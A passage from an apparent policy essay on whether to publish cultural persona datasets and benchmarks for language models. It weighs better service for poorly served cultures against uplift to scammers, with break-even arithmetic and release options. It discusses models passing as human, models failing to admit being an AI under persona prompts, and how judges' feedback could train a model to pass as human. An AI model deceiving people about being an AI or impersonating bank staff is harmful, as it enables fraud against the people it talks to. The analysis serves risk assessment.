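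The most cautious position is that nobody should simulate people at all. Olteanu and colleagues summarise objections by Agnew and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues that would remain even if models were more accurate. If a model replaces members of a minority group in a study, those people lose their say in it, even if the model predicts their answers perfectly. Olteanu and colleagues also describe "Grandpa Brian", an AI account run by Meta that presented itself as a retired African-American entrepreneur with an invented life story. A clear AI label would stop users from thinking Brian was real, but retired African-American entrepreneurs would still have no say in what the account tells users.

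Neither group of critics seems to want a complete ban. Wang and colleagues accept simulated participants in pilot studies, and the objection that Olteanu and colleagues attribute to Agnew and colleagues is about replacing people in research. A ban would also take away the simulated students that novice teachers practise on, even though this use doesn't deprive any real student of a say. It wouldn't remove the capability, because general-purpose models already follow persona prompts, but evaluators would know less about how well the models do it.

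One could also argue that one more benchmark or dataset adds negligible risk. Kapoor and colleagues come closest to this position, but they ask for evidence of marginal risk rather than assuming it's negligible. The argument is strong for lists of personas. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* already offers 6 million invented Americans, 6 million invented Japanese people and 21 million invented Indians. According to *Nemotron-Personas-USA*, the American set covers more than 560 occupations, includes 970,000 different full names and permits commercial use. An impostor would gain very little from another list like this.

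The argument is much weaker for material that has no public equivalent, such as thousands of chats in which bank employees explain how they spotted an outsider. It also relies on the lack of evidence that cultural benchmarks help impostors, but nobody has run a trial that could provide it. And it could justify a long series of releases that each add only a little to the last.

### What users in poorly served cultures stand to lose

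All of these positions must account for the people current models serve badly. In *CCBENCH*, GPT-5.2's advice usually didn't fit patients' customs, even when the prompt listed those customs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their training data overrepresents English-language internet text and Western cultures.

Models also do worse in smaller languages. Schwager and colleagues measured how much a model's predicted comments differed in meaning from what real users wrote, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2. Before extra training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.42 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.58 in Luxembourgish. The Luxembourgish comments came from a news site and the others from X, so part of the difference may come from the source. Larger models might do better than this one, which dates from 2024.

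Withholding cultural data would most hurt users whose cultures are poorly represented online. Developers don't need a special dataset to make a model useful to Californians, because the web has plenty of text by and about them, but a developer who wants a model to give sensible advice to an Igbo family may have very little else to work with. If evaluators withhold the data, the family will keep getting advice meant for people from other cultures.

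The same people might also have more to lose from fraud. If few foreign scammers can write convincing Igbo, a model that writes it well could help them more than a model that writes English slightly better. The phishing figures from Japan are only weak evidence that a language barrier protects people from fraud, but we can't rule out that it does for smaller languages.

Evaluators can reduce the conflict between cultural competence and misuse by choosing which improvements to reward. A patient needs a model that understands her customs, while an impostor may only need one that sounds local. In Schwager and colleagues' study, training on real Luxembourgish comments improved the form of the replies but not their meaning. Such training gives Luxembourgers very little and might still help an impostor. Training a model on questions about local food, law and medicine would probably help Luxembourgers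 more and impostors less.

The people concerned should also have some say. Luo and colleagues argue that community members should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, not just comment on the finished results. For example, a Luxembourgish patients' group might want better medical advice but object to a dataset of everyday chat, which an evaluator who didn't consult them could easily publish.

### A break-even case

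A small uplift to scammers could cancel out a modest benefit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that releasing a cultural dataset would improve a model enough to prevent 2,500 errors a year, such as meal plans that ignore a religious fast, and that each error would have cost a user $50. The benefit is $125,000 a year. Suppose also that scammers who use cultural personas already make a million attempts a year, that one in a thousand succeeds, and that each success costs the victim $5,000. Victims then lose $5 million a year. If the dataset helped scammers succeed 25 more times a year, a 2.5% increase, the added losses would equal the benefit.

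The release breaks even if it leads to 25 more successful scams, because 25 × $5,000 is also $125,000. The number of successes would rise from 1,000 to 1,025, an increase of 2.5%. If B is the benefit, N the number of attempts, p the success rate and L the loss from each success, the break-even uplift ratio is

U = 1 + B / (N × p × L) = 1 + 125,000 / 5,000,000 = 1.025.

If the true ratio is higher than this, the release costs more than it saves.

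This assumes that all the scammers use the improved model. If only some do, the model has to help each of them more for the release to cause the same total loss.

| Share of attempts that use the improved model | Break-even uplift ratio |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.025 |
| 10% | 1.25 |
| 1% | 3.5 |

An evaluator needs to know how many scammers would switch to the model and how much it would help them. If scammers already have a model that works equally well, the uplift ratio is 1 and releasing the new one causes no additional losses.

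No existing benchmark measures this ratio, because cultural benchmarks score a model's outputs and don't count successful scams. The phishing experiments come closer because they count people who clicked, but they compare types of email and don't measure how much money people lost.

Even an uplift trial couldn't realistically detect a ratio as small as 1.025. Suppose that 30% of impostors pass without the model, and that successful scams rise in proportion to the passing rate. The trial would then need about 59,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 30.75%, compared with 623 to detect a ratio of 1.25. If only 1% of attempts used the model, a higher passing rate alone couldn't cancel out the benefit, because that would take a ratio of 3.5, which means a passing rate of 105%.

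The evaluator would also have to decide how much each group's gains and losses should count. At the break-even point, many users, perhaps patients in Nairobi, save $50 each, while 25 victims, perhaps firms in Frankfurt, lose $5,000 each. If the evaluator thinks a dollar lost to fraud should count twice as much as a dollar saved, the acceptable rise falls from 2.5% to 1.25%.

The calculation leaves out some people, such as real Kenyan accountants, who could lose business if payments teams start to distrust emails from Nairobi. A patient who follows bad advice might also suffer harm that $50 doesn't cover. Break-even calculations help evaluators find which unknown numbers matter most, but it would be a mistake to publish a dataset just because the total is slightly above zero.

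### What evaluators can do

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The main options have different costs.

| Option | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score service instead of passing | Stops rewarding models for seeming local | Simulated patients and customers may stay less realistic |
| Report disclosure beside fidelity | Shows which models admit to being an AI while playing a persona | Extra testing, with no effect on someone who tells the model to lie |
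| Withhold fine-tuning data or judges' feedback | Makes it harder to train a model to pass | Outsiders can't fully check the results or use the data to help neglected cultures |
| Stage access | Lets vetted researchers look for problems first | Paperwork, and an advantage for well-connected laboratories |
| Run an uplift trial first | Measures how much the release helps impostors | Delay, expense and an imprecise answer |

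Evaluators should by default score how well a model serves users, because this takes few resources and is what most users want. But as benchmarks become more realistic, they can drift towards rewarding models for passing as people. Huang and colleagues suggest that a future test could use a program to tell simulated users from real ones, and count near-chance accuracy as a sign of success. That's a reasonable way to check a simulation, but it would also reward models for being hard to tell from people.

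Some useful simulations need realism, and disclosure scores are most helpful for those. Suppose one model scores 82 for fidelity and admits to being an AI 15% of the time when sincerely asked, while another scores 80 and admits it 90% of the time. A company building a practice patient for nurses would probably prefer the second, but the first would rank higher in a table that listed only fidelity. The evaluator would have to measure fidelity and disclosure with the same persona prompt, because one sentence of instructions can completely change the disclosure rate.

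Judges' feedback deserves more protection than it usually gets. On tasks that a language model judged, Zhou and colleagues had the judge explain how each reply could improve, let the model being trained try again with that advice, and trained it on both attempts. Training with this feedback and automatic rewards raised their finished model's average score across 23 tasks from 41.1 to 64.6. If human judges explained why they had taken a chat partner for a machine, a developer could use the same method to teach a model to pass as human.

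Researchers and defenders also need those explanations, so withholding all of them would be a mistake. The Finnish study was informative largely because Segersven and Henttonen reported why the judges decided as they did. A sensible compromise would be to publish a summary and share the full transcripts on request. Impostors could still learn something from the summary, but much less than from thousands of labelled examples.

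Staged access works only if each stage has a condition. The stages of Persona Hub's release limited how much data people could get but didn't control who got it. An evaluator could instead give a dataset to vetted researchers for six months and widen access only if they find that it doesn't substantially help misuse. Vetting can easily exclude the wrong people. A small research group in Nairobi may not have the contacts or paperwork of a large American laboratory, even though it should probably be the first to get a dataset about Kenyans.

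An uplift trial is the only one of these options that measures the effect directly, and it needn't cost vastly more than a large benchmark. Running Huang and colleagues' benchmark once on GPT-6 Astra costs about $2,100, based on the average cost per task they report. The trial with Kenyan accountants would cost less than $5,000 in prizes, plus the cost of recruitment. That's too much to spend on a quiz about public holidays, but reasonable for a dataset designed to make personas convincing to insiders.

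### A test of health advice

Researchers who build a test like *CCBENCH*, which checks whether a model's advice fits a patient's customs, should publish it. Patients who currently get poor advice could benefit a lot, while a scammer would learn very little from the test.

The researchers' time would be better spent making the scores accurate. The automatic marks in *CCBENCH* often differed from those of human annotators, so a developer who trained a model on them might improve its score without improving its advice. The researchers could pay patients and nurses from each culture to check the marking. They could also keep some questions private, because a model that has seen the answers will get an inflated score.

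The simulated patients need slightly more care, because their instructions explain how a model can suggest a culture without naming it. Researchers can publish the finished conversations, which are enough to run the test, and share the instructions with people who want to check how the conversations were made. An uplift trial would be a waste of money here.

### A survey simulator

A simulator that predicts how a country would answer a poll gives impostors very little help, partly because national surveys are often already public. Researchers can usually release the questions, the scores and the simulated national averages, as long as they label the averages as simulated.

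More caution makes sense when the simulator covers small or vulnerable groups. In the example from Luo and colleagues, a government uses simulated immigrants to plan deportations. An AI label wouldn't help, because the officials already know the immigrants are simulated. Scoring how well a model serves people from a culture, instead of how well it passes as one of them, wouldn't help either, since the officials only want accurate predictions.

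Luo and colleagues propose conditions that suit this case better. Members of the group should help design the simulation, and its developers should check the results against what the community reports about its own experience. The simulation's funder shouldn't control that check. If the developers can't meet the conditions for a group, they should leave that group out and say so prominently. These rules would restrain a government that wants to act lawfully, but one that ignores them could still misuse a simulator it already has. The researchers should therefore withhold detailed models of such groups until the conditions are met.

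They should also leave out personal information that the simulator doesn't need. *Synthia* (2025) built personas from social media posts and released them with data on the social network behind them. The network data could help researchers study how arguments spread or how to reduce polarisation, but a survey simulator only has to predict answers, so including such data would add a privacy risk for no clear benefit.

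### A test of passing as a bank employee

A test of whether a model can pass as a bank employee measures a skill that fraudsters want, so the usual case for publishing a benchmark is much weaker. Criminals would learn from a public leaderboard which model to use, and developers would have a reason to compete at impersonation. People who need help with their accounts wouldn't benefit, because a bank's chatbot can answer their questions while being open about being an AI. A bank that wants to compare chatbots should test how well they help customers and whether they admit to being machines.

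A bank might still have a good reason to run the test, since criminals already phone Japanese companies while posing as bank staff. The bank would want to know whether a model makes this easier and which bank procedures stop it. An uplift trial could compare outsiders who use the model with outsiders who don't, with real employees and customers as judges but no real accounts. The bank could share the full results with the model's provider and other banks, but keep the transcripts and the judges' explanations private.

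Huang and colleagues could object that outsiders can't check a secret test, which is a fair concern, especially if the result would embarrass the bank or the provider. An independent auditor with full access could publish the sample size, the method and the approximate uplift, and leave out the names of the models if the differences between them would help criminals choose one.

The bank should also publish the defences that keep working after criminals know about them. For example, customers can hang up and call the number on their bank card, and a fraudster who knows they do this still can't answer that call. If employees can spot fake colleagues by their overly tidy sentences, publishing that tip will teach fraudsters to write messier ones.
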